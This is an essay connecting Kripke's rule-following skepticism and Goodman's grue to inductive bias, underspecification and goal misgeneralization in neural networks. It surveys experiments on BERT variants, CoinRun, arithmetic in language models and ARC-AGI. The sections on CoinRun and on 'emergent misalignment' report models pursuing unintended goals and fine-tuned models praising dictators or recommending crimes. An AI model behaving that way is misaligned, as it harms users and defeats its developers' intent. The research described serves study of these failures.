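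David Wolpert proved a general result of this kind in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), one of several results that became known as the no-free-lunch theorems. If predictions are either right or wrong, and only errors on cases outside the training data count, then every learning method has the same expected error when averaged over all possible rules with equal weight. Even the usual practice of testing two methods on held-back data and keeping the better one does no better, on this average, than keeping the worse one.

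The proof depends on giving every rule equal weight, which already assumes that the decided cases carry no information about the undecided ones. If rules with few exceptions are more common than patchwork rules, a method that favors them will do better than one that does not. The theorem shows only that no learner can succeed in every possible world, and it leaves open whether rules with few exceptions are more common in ours.

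Wolpert's result also assumes there is a correct rule, since otherwise there would be no errors to count. It concerns underdetermination and does not support Kripke's skeptic.

If 16 rules fit the data equally well, a learner needs something besides the data to choose among them. Whatever plays this role is called its inductive bias. A learner that prefers the rule with the fewest features will choose "convict everyone who exceeded the limit" and convict in every emergency, while one that convicts as rarely as the record allows will acquit in every emergency. Both are right about all 12 decided kinds of case. A learner with no bias could only report that the rules split eight to eight on each undecided kind.

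Courts sometimes state their biases openly. Under the rule of lenity, for example, American judges are supposed to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. A neural network's bias is harder to find. The network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes gradually to reduce errors on the examples. The network's bias depends on the formula's structure, how the training procedure changes the weights, the weights' starting values and the order of the examples.

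### Green, grue and natural meanings

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) why "choose the simplest rule", the tie-breaker many people would use, is less definite than it sounds. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his example, an object is "grue" if it is green before some specified time and blue from then on. Every emerald examined before that time fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two hypotheses imply different colors for emeralds afterward.

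Which hypothesis counts as simpler depends on which words a speaker starts with. To an English speaker, "grue" looks more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a time. Let "bleen" mean blue before that time and green from then on. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before that time and bleen from then on, so "green" would look more complicated to them.

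The length of a legal rule also depends on the available vocabulary. A ban on murder is short, but someone who had only the word "killing" would need to add exceptions for self-defense and much else. If English had a single word for exceeding the speed limit without an emergency, the rule that acquits the driver with the bleeding passenger would be as short as the rule that convicts her.

Goodman's own answer was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", because people have used it in successful predictions far more often. The choice then depends on how a community has used its words, so his answer is closer to the reply from shared practice than to an appeal to simplicity.

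David Lewis, another American philosopher, thought that some vocabularies are better than others. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he argued that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things that have them really resemble each other. Having unit electric charge is a perfectly natural property. Addition is less natural than that, and Lewis thought quaddition was "worse by a disjunction" than addition because its instances include two different kinds of calculation. On his view, the correct interpretation of a speaker gives her words the most natural meanings that fit her use of them. Jones's record fits both plus and quus, but plus is more natural, so on this view he means plus.

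Lewis's proposal goes beyond the appeal to simplicity that Kripke set aside because, on Lewis's view, naturalness is part of what makes it true that Jones meant plus. It also resembles Moore's legal realism, but it doesn't require the thing a word stands for to have a hidden structure that scientists might discover.

The encyclopedia lists several objections to this view. Paul Boghossian sees no single notion of naturalness that covers both mathematical functions and the properties that figure in laws of nature. Others point out that Jones knows what he means by "plus" without comparing the naturalness of different functions. It is also unclear why Jones should have special authority about what he means if objective naturalness decides it. Boghossian's objection seems the most damaging for Kripke's example. Lewis had independent reasons to rank physical properties, because his account of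 scientific laws needs such a ranking, but that account does not tell us how to rank addition against quaddition. The objection about Jones's knowledge is weaker, since people often know a fact without knowing what makes it true.

Even if Lewis was right about meaning, his answer would not help predict what a learner does. "Plus" may mean the most natural function that fits, while a machine trained on the same sums learns whichever function its bias favors. Between 2019 and 2021, three groups of researchers showed experimentally how differently equally successful learners can generalize.

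### One hundred models with the same lessons

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the same model 100 times on the same examples to classify whether one sentence implied a second, contradicted it or did neither. Each run started with BERT, a language model Google had already released, and added a small classifier on top. The runs differed only in the classifier's starting weights and the order of the examples.

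On new examples from the same source as the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also tended to make the same mistakes. Of 9,815 test examples, all 100 models got 6,526 right, and all 100 got another 526 wrong. From these results alone, the models would have seemed interchangeable.

The researchers then used a second test set, HANS, to find out whether the models had learned to use sentence structure or only a shortcut. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. It fails when the subject and object are swapped, because "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. The models' accuracy on these swaps ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. When a phrase such as "behind the manager" separated the subject from its verb, accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%. The models agreed with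 each other on passive sentences, where none scored above 4%.

McCoy and his colleagues attributed the variation to BERT's weak inductive bias. Training stops improving a network when no small change in its weights reduces the error. In their view, there are many such stopping points and BERT has no strong tendency toward any of them, so chance factors, such as the order of the examples, determine where it ends up. They suggested using models with stronger biases, or training data that better represent the neglected kinds of sentence.

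They also contrasted the models with children, who hear very different sentences while growing up and still arrive at similar grammars. Kripke had treated it as a brute fact that people who learn from the same few sums go on in the same way. These 100 models generalized differently even though they were trained on the same examples, which suggests that human agreement owes much to something other than the examples.

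### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that this problem affects machine learning in general. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. These models may behave very differently on other data, and ordinary testing gives no reason to choose one over another.

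Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknown numbers, the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the average time D for which they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the reported cases can be used to estimate only this difference. A growth rate of 0.1 per day fits a disease with β = 1.1 and D = 1 day, but also one with β = 0.15 and D = 20 days. In the model, about 0.4% of the population would be infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 30% at the peak of the second. D'Amour and his colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data and found that the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure happened to start.

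The disease has a definite infectious period, which doctors can measure by observing patients, but the early case counts alone don't determine it. This is underdetermination without Kripke's doubt about whether there is a fact to find.

The researchers distinguished underspecification from cases in which a worse rule scores better on the training data. Some models for diagnosing skin lesions, for example, had relied on ink marks that doctors drew around lesions they thought cancerous. Because those marks reflect the doctors' judgment, a model that ignores them may score worse than one that uses them. In an underspecified problem, the better rule would have scored just as well, but the training procedure returned another one by chance.

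To see how often this happens in practice, they retrained several kinds of model, changing only small details such as the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. Fifty copies of a standard image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A larger classifier, pre-trained on far more images, was more accurate, but its accuracy still varied far more on some distorted photographs than on clear ones.

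They found something similar in 100 language models based on BERT that scored how similar two sentences were. The models all did about equally well on the standard test, but they differed when comparing sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking". Some models' scores tracked the share of women in each profession much more closely than others' did, with correlations ranging from 0.3 to 0.7. A company that trained only one of these models could not tell from the standard test score whether that model relied strongly on gender stereotypes.

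### The coin at the end of the level

The learners in these experiments sorted or scored inputs, while Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied programs that act. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions in an environment, and training adjusts it to earn more reward. Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only way to earn any.

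During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, beside a wall. "Go to the coin" and "go to the right" therefore earned the same reward in every game. When the researchers placed the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but acts as if it had a goal other than the intended one.

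Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. So few levels could make such a difference because, as in the counting example, even one case that fits only one of the rules separates them, and a level with the coin in the middle is such a case. Another thousand levels with the coin at the right would still have fitted both rules.

The agent might have been heading for the wall rather than simply going right, since both rules fitted the training games. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept going right. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimated future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The critic and the part that chose the agent's moves had generalized differently, although they were trained together on the same games.

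Saying which goal an agent has also requires a choice among rules that fit. Langosco and his colleagues wrote the inference as a formula:

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) η(R)

Here τ is the observed behavior, R is a possible goal, p(τ | R) is the probability of that behavior if R is the goal, and η(R) is the weight an observer gives to R before watching. If two goals make the observed behavior equally probable, watching the agent will not change their relative weights. An observer who says that the agent's goal is "go right" rather than "go right until next Tuesday" is relying on her own bias. The researchers admitted that useful starting weights are generally hard to define.

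### What later experiments changed

Later researchers showed that the failure in CoinRun can be avoided by giving the agent data that the original training record lacked. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and varied where the coin could appear during training. Spreading it over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that never saw a displaced coin in its original training but kept learning in the new levels, without any reward there.

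Langosco and his colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it seemed to follow color over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and found a different explanation. The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid alone.

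In one experiment they trained 100 agents on yellow lines against a black background and then offered them a red line and a green line. Roughly equal numbers preferred red and green, and many had no strong preference, although the agents differed only in their random seed. The result illustrates Goodman's point about vocabulary. "Yellow" is one simple word in English, but in the agent's input it is a combination of two features, red and green, and either one alone fitted the training record. This explanation is incomplete, because an agent's choice between red and green lines predicted only about half of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line.

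Other experiments come closer to the counting example because their training data fit two known rules. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), networks learned to classify strings of brackets. The nesting rule accepts a string if its brackets are properly nested, and the counting rule accepts it if it has as many opening as closing brackets. Only the counting rule accepts the string ")(". A trained network that scores 100% on strings like this is applying the nesting rule, and one that scores 0% is applying the counting rule.

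*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes a similar experiment on English questions, in which the training data fitted both a rule about grammatical structure and a cruder rule about word order. Scores across 80 random seeds clustered near 0% and 100%, so most networks applied one rule or the other consistently. Larger networks were more consistent. When the training data mostly favored the structural rule, three-layer networks scored around 70%, as if they had no consistent rule. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%, so the seed still affected which rule they applied.

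McCoy's 100 models also fall into two groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a finding by Juneja and colleagues that models relying on sentence structure and models relying on shared words occupy separate regions of possible weights. This supports McCoy's suggestion that training can end in different regions, though it points to two main ones for this task. The training data were also less ambiguous than they seemed. According to *Generalization in NLI* (2021), larger models and longer training improve results on HANS, and longer training helps because the data contain a few examples like those in HANS, which models take longer to learn.

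By contrast, *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 language model training runs from scratch, across several model sizes, and found that accuracy was generally consistent across random seeds. On four standard tests, the only two outliers were models with 410 million parameters whose error had jumped suddenly during training. However, these tests were not designed to distinguish between two rules that fit the training data equally well, and McCoy's models had also looked alike until he gave them such a test.

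*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports the same pattern in six versions of a speech recognition model that differed only in their random seed. Their error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on recordings like those in the training data, but differed by as much as 8.57 points on a different collection. The version with the lowest error rate on the familiar recordings had the highest on the other collection. As far as the published record shows, nobody had repeated such experiments on the largest models by September 2026, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek thought it infeasible to retrain such models hundreds of times.

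### What a trained network leaves open

In the counting example, the record leaves open what a learner will do next. But once a network has been trained, its weights are fixed, and they determine its output for any given input by arithmetic. If the system chooses among possible outputs at random, the weights determine the probability of each. Engineers may have to run the network to learn what it will do, but that was settled before they ran it. For example, the CoinRun agent was disposed to run past a coin in the middle of a level before anyone had put one there.

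The parallel with Kripke therefore fails here. Kripke's skeptic denies that the fact about what Jones would answer settles what Jones meant, but not that there is such a fact. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the skeptic's argument to language models and respond to an appeal to dispositions by asking how one knows that the disposition is for plus and not quus. But for any sum short enough to run, one can find the model's disposition by running it. If it outputs 5 for 68 + 57, its disposition is clear, but the result does not show whether it is adding badly or computing quus perfectly, because its weights are the same on either description.

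In his 1982 book, Kripke considered whether Jones could answer the skeptic by saying that he means whatever function a certain calculating machine embodies. Kripke argued that if Jones means a program, the skeptic can give its instructions a deviant interpretation, as she did with "count". If Jones means a physical machine, it is as finite as he is, and it can also break down. Its wires may melt or its gears slip, so that it prints something other than the sum.

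Jones will want to disregard the answers the machine gives when it breaks down, but Kripke pointed out that the machine's physical makeup alone does not determine which of its movements are breakdowns. A slipping gear would usually be a fault, but an engineer could have designed the gear to slip because she wanted the result. An output is an error only relative to what the designer intended, and the skeptic can ask the same question about the designer's intentions that she asked about Jones's.

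Trained networks make this harder to overlook. A technician can check a pocket calculator's circuits against the designer's plan, but nobody decides what each weight in a neural network should be. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin with every part working as training had left it, so inspecting the hardware would not have revealed a fault. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a check for such failures that compares how much of the intended reward an agent earns with how well it scores on the suspected alternative goal, which was not used in training. A high score on the alternative goal shows that the agent has not merely become incompetent, but the result counts as a failure only because the designers wanted the intended goal instead.

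CoinRun's designers set a clear standard, since their reward function gives 10 points for the coin wherever it lies. McCoy's models also had a clear standard, because competent English speakers agree that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor." For practical purposes, only the models' behavior was uncertain, and the tests resolved that uncertainty.

In the maze with the yellow gem, by contrast, the designers had rewarded the agent for reaching yellow lines, and the test mazes contained none. Langosco and his colleagues therefore wrote that the agent had misgeneralized *if* its job was to collect lines, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek added the same condition. If the designers had wanted yellow things, the agent would have been right in 89% of the trials. If they had never considered the matter, more trials would measure the agent's tendency more precisely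 but would not show which object was correct. Retraining the agent with another seed might send it to the red line instead, but that would not make the red line correct either.

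## How language models extend a rule beyond their examples

The designers of the maze with the yellow gem had set no standard for the new case. Addition has an undisputed standard, so researchers can mark a program's answers to unfamiliar sums right or wrong. Barman and colleagues did this with language models, programs that learn to continue text from a vast but finite body of writing. They argue that this writing plays the same role as Jones's past sums, and that passing a fixed test only adds to the record.

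Researchers proposed testing two abilities that they think any learner needs to get beyond its examples. The first is abstraction, which means replacing particular numbers with variables to form a general formula. The second is recursion, which means repeatedly applying a procedure to its own result. They tested ten openly available models, the largest with 70 billion weights.

### Formulas and long sums

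To test abstraction, the researchers paired each of 214 school word problems with a second problem that has the same structure but a different story and numbers. In one original problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In its partner, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, sets aside 89 and 53 for two kinds of testing and sells the rest for $17 each. The formula (a − b − c) × d gives the daily income in both. Each model had to solve the second problem directly, write a formula for the first, and then apply its own formula to the second problem's numbers.

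Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, which have about 32 and 8 billion weights, scored similarly when solving problems directly, with 91.6% and 90.2% correct. When they had to apply their own formulas, they got 86.9% and 72.0% correct.

Some of these failures came from a wrong formula and others from a correct formula applied incorrectly. To test how much the arithmetic mattered, the researchers increased the largest number in each problem to 13 digits. Qwen3-32B had written correct formulas for 191 of the 214 problems. It applied 181 of them correctly to the original numbers but only 90 to the longer ones. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although more than 85% of its formulas were still correct. Qwen3-32B got 45.3% of the long-number problems right when it could solve them directly, with every quantity labeled, and 43.5% when it used its own formula, so having to use a formula was not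 the main obstacle.

For recursion, the researchers wrote out a procedure for addition in the prompt. The model adds the last digits of the two numbers and any carry, writes the resulting digit, removes the last digit from both numbers and repeats until nothing is left. With 95 + 17, it first adds 5 and 7, writes 2 and carries 1. It then adds 9, 1 and the carry, writes 1 to the left of the 2 and carries 1, which becomes the first digit of 112. The models had to list the state of the calculation at every step before giving the sum.

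Qwen3-32B correctly solved 90% of five-digit addition problems and 39% of 35-digit ones. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 82% to 0% over the same range.

Even when Qwen3-32B got a sum right, it usually had not followed the procedure. Given 55900 + 40560, it struck off the digits properly but wrote down a zero at every step. Its working produced 100000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96460. Barman and colleagues count only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums as correct executions of the rule. They also report in an appendix that even lenient scoring finds no correct execution, which is hard to reconcile with that count. Across all lengths up to 50 digits, only 28 of the model's 594 correct sums matched the result of its own working.

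The same gap appeared in geometry, where the prompt stated a test for, say, whether three points lie on a line. OLMo-2, a model with 32 billion weights, answered 57.4% of these yes-or-no questions correctly but gave a sound derivation for only 17.6%.

### Slips and other rules

Barman and colleagues conclude that the models have not mastered abstraction or recursion. They think anyone who has acquired the rule for addition should be able to extend it to longer numbers, with accuracy falling at most gradually because of limits such as memory. They compare the models' sharper declines to the difference between plus and quus.

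But making a slip in a long calculation is different from following another rule. Most adults would fail to add two 35-digit numbers in their heads, and nobody would infer that they mean something other than addition by "plus". If Qwen3-32B were equally likely to slip at every digit, its 90% accuracy on five-digit sums would mean that it got about 98% of digits right, and it would get 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of 35-digit sums right. It actually got 39% right, which is not far below that. The same calculation predicts 25% for Llama-3.1-70B, which got none right, so its performance must have worsened in some further way as the numbers grew.

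Qwen3-32B's written working doesn't support the claim that it was computing quus instead of addition either. The working shows that the model ignored the procedure in the prompt, but many procedures compute addition. A bookkeeper who was told to use an abacus, but only pretended to and did the sum in her head, would be disobeying the instruction but still adding.

The results of a second group of experiments are harder to explain as slips. The researchers trained smaller models on 50,000 sums with numbers up to a fixed length, then tested them on slightly longer numbers.

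| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct up to that length | Correct 1–2 digits beyond | Correct 3–4 digits beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.67% | 15.85% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with digit positions marked | 20 digits | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |

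If Llama-3.2-1B had made only occasional errors, it would still have got about nine in ten of the 16- and 17-digit sums right, but it got only one in a thousand. This looks like quus, but quus gives a definite answer beyond its limit. The researchers scored only whether a model's whole answer was correct, so their scores cannot show whether the wrong answers followed another rule or none.

A more ordinary explanation is also possible, which is that a model that has never handled a sixteenth digit may lose track of which digits belong in the same column. The fourth row of the table supports this. When the researchers marked each digit's position but gave the model nothing about how to carry, its score just beyond the training range rose from zero to 72.85%. Barman and colleagues describe the markers as an inductive bias that accounts for most of the improvement. They also concede that their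 tests do not fully separate reading long numerals from applying the rule for addition.

One way to tell whether someone has made a slip or is following a different rule is to improve the conditions. A person who adds badly in her head does better with pencil and paper, while a person who means quus will still answer 5. Barman and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode switched off, which kept them from reasoning at length before they answered, and gave none of the models a calculator. The models were also much weaker than the leading systems of 2026. The experiments therefore show that a model can score well on a test without being able to carry out a stated procedure, but not that language models in general follow quus-like rules.

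### Puzzles with an unstated rule

The best models have become much better at choosing the right rule, which is a different task from carrying out a stated one. The software engineer François Chollet introduced a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, in 2019. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder version. Each puzzle shows two to five pairs of colored grids, and in each pair an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

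As with the pupil's exercises, more than one rule always fits the examples. If three examples show blue squares dropping to the bottom of the grid, the rule may be that blue squares fall or that all squares fall, and the two rules give different answers if the new grid contains a red square. The correct answer is the one the puzzle's author intended, and the organizers checked that other people would reach it too. They had 407 members of the public try candidate puzzles and kept a puzzle only if at least two people had independently solved it. Between 2 and 10 people attempted each puzzle, and the puzzles' success rates averaged 75%.

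In Yablon's terms, this selection removes puzzles with a lot of causal indeterminacy but does not reduce Kripkean indeterminacy. The agreement is also weaker than it may sound, because a puzzle needs only two successes in ten attempts to be kept. Still, people sometimes agreed on a rule that did not fit the examples perfectly. A few puzzles contained cells that were colored wrongly by mistake. The testers treated those cells as errors and solved the puzzles anyway, whereas Kripke's skeptic would have treated the cells as part of the rule.

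In May 2025 the best models scored 3.0%, and Chollet and colleagues regarded any score under 5% as noise. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, which only matched earlier top scores, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In little more than a year, models went from almost never finding the rule that people find to finding it in about nine out of ten puzzles.

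Barman and colleagues write that we should not expect models to learn rule-following from finite use. The ARC results count against this as a prediction about behavior, but they do not affect it as a claim about justification, because even a model that solved every puzzle would have given only finitely many answers.

The scores also have weaknesses. *ARC-AGI-2*'s organizers keep most test puzzles private, but they have to send some of these to companies' models for scoring, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges that those puzzles may have leaked. A system that gives the same answer as a person may also have found it differently. In a 2020 competition on the first version of the puzzles, the entrants together solved 49% of the private set, mostly by having a computer test huge numbers of candidate programs against the examples.

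A third version, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September 2026, in a standard set-up that let the model keep notes. The scores depend on how many moves a model needs compared with a person, so they are not shares of games solved. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level as (human moves ÷ model's moves)², so a model that needs 100 moves where a person needs 10 scores 1% on that level.

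These games also show how much test conditions can matter. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the official test, which discarded its reasoning after every move. OpenAI then ran the same model with its reasoning kept and its older notes condensed, and it scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The higher figure is OpenAI's own, but if it is right, much of the low score came from the model losing its earlier reasoning, and the 7.8% is not evidence that it followed a strange rule.

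A language model's success on new games may depend heavily on how familiar the rules are. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on a private collection of puzzle games. The Decoder reports that in one game built from common mechanics, the model stated the hidden rules before making a move. It had no evidence from that game yet, so it must have drawn on its earlier training. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, although his tests cannot show what data Anthropic used.

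People also bring assumptions to a puzzle. Chollet and colleagues designed their puzzles around assumptions they consider innate in humans, such as that objects persist and can be counted. A model will continue the examples as people do if it shares these assumptions, but not if it has picked up different ones.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Each ARC puzzle has an intended rule, and people check that it can be found. Developers usually have no such check when they fine-tune a language model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to adapt it to a particular job. They hope the model learns what they intended.

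In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate of such answers in their study as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

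All 6,000 examples fit both the rule "write flawed code and otherwise behave normally" and the rule "do harm whenever someone asks for help". As in CoinRun, no training example could distinguish the two rules, because all of them were about code.

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the same flawed code but had the user request it for a computer security course. The broad misbehavior largely disappeared. Flawed code would harm a user who wanted a working program, but here it helped the user teach students to spot flaws, so harm was a poor description of what the examples had in common.

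The contrast does not always appear. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a model with 14 billion weights, the ordinary flawed code led to misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases and the course material in 4.5% to 8.0%, the opposite of the expected result. Nadaf found the expected difference only in a finer measurement of how the first step of training changed the probability of harmful answers.

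The broad effect is well established. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model fine-tuned on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly. Correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misaligned answer rates of 16.67% to 35.00% for several models and fields.

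At these rates, most answers were still acceptable. The models followed neither the broad rule nor the narrow one consistently, so "the model learned to be malicious" is a convenient summary of a tendency rather than a rule with a definite extension.

The effect extends beyond harmful behavior. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 now-obsolete names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then took on a nineteenth-century persona on other subjects, though the effect was much weaker in openly available models. The narrower rule "use old names for birds" would also have fitted every example. Clarke and colleagues add that what a model learns from such examples can depend heavily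 on which contrasting examples accompany them.

### Why the broad rule comes more easily

These results look surprising when the training data is described in ordinary terms. "Give bad advice about cars" seems a narrower and simpler rule than "be a villain", so a learner biased toward simple rules should learn the narrower one.

The broad rule is nevertheless easier for the models to learn. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that training reaches the general solution more readily than the narrow one, judged by its efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues also looked for a narrow solution themselves. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and varied how the size of the training steps changed over time, but no run fit the advice equally well while behaving clearly better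 elsewhere. They tested only one model and one set of advice, so the result shows that a narrow solution is hard to reach this way but doesn't rule one out.

Goodman's point about vocabulary suggests why a language model trained to give dangerous advice about cars might also give dangerous advice on other subjects. A model starts with whatever distinctions helped it predict human writing. A writer who gives dangerous advice on one subject is more likely to do so on another, so representing kinds of writer helps a model predict text. If the model already has something like a single feature for a malicious speaker, "answer as that speaker would" is a shorter rule than "answer as that speaker would about cars, and helpfully about everything else", which adds an exception.

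*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) gives a more general version of this idea. It measures a solution's simplicity by the length of its description, and suggests that a model's first, broad training shortens the description of some complicated solutions, so the model can learn them from fewer examples. A villain, for instance, is complicated to describe from scratch, but a model already trained on many novels and court reports may need a shorter description.

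Wang and colleagues found evidence for such a feature. They used a sparse autoencoder, a method that breaks down a network's internal activity into many separate features, and looked for those that grew stronger after fine-tuning on bad advice. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused the model to give malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made such answers less frequent.

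Wang and colleagues also trained a model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for wrong advice. Each reward is a single number, which carries far less information than 6,000 written answers, yet broad misbehavior appeared here too. They inferred that the broad behavior is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival explanation, based on a study of models trained on insecure code. In this account, fine-tuning on a narrow task wears away the training that had made the model safe, so the model gives malicious answers it was already capable of giving. One result from Zhang and colleagues fits this explanation. When they fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, even the highest-voted answers produced some broad misalignment, although the lowest-voted ones produced more.

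Weakened safety training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues also found the effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and their models did not become malicious after fine-tuning on correct advice. Weakened safety training also doesn't explain why a model would begin to talk like someone from the 19th century.

Nadaf tried to test more directly whether the broad behavior depends on a structure that exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf took a model that had not been fine-tuned and extracted the directions of internal activity that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while blocking the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the extracted directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers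 misaligned.

This is strong evidence that the directions matter, at least in the one model Nadaf studied. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow lesson, so the experiment does not show that a model could have learned to give the bad advice without taking on the bad character.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) found a surprisingly regular pattern in how fine-tuned models extend a persona beyond the field they were trained on. It compared how often the models showed the persona in that field with how often they showed it elsewhere. After a standard transformation of the percentages, the points fell close to a line, and models of different sizes from the Qwen and Llama families shared the same line. Unlike McCoy's 100 copies of BERT, these models generalized in much the same way, even though different companies made them,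 which suggests that they share much of the inductive bias involved.

That bias can change, however. A network processes its input through a sequence of layers, and when Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned only the later layers on unsafe behavior, the models still learned the behavior but carried less of it into other fields. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model first without any standing instructions can make what it later learns under particular instructions spread more widely. Developers who want the narrow rule may therefore be able to get it by changing the learner, even where they cannot find an example that separates the two rules.

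### Looking inside the model

Researchers can record and change the activity of every part of a language model, which gives them the kind of access to it that Kripke's skeptic granted Jones to his own mind. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used this access in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* to find out how four models do arithmetic.

Researchers gave the models short problems such as 226 − 68, in which both numbers and the answer were below about 1,000. To find which parts of a model produced the answer, they recorded a part's activity while the model worked on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and inserted it into the calculation of 226 − 68. If the model's answer shifted toward that of the other problem, the part contributed to the calculation. A small set of parts accounted for 96% of the performance of the main model they studied, Llama3-8B. In its later layers, about 200 neurons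 (individual units) per layer performed most of the calculation.

Each of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One became active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when one of the numbers fell within certain limits. For 226 − 68, several neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they usually put it ahead of the alternatives, although no single neuron picks it out. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems with that pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points.

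This evidence shows that the model was neither looking up memorized sums nor adding column by column as schoolchildren do, although either description would have fitted its correct answers equally well. Internal evidence can therefore reduce underdetermination, because two procedures that give the same answers may depend on different parts of the model.

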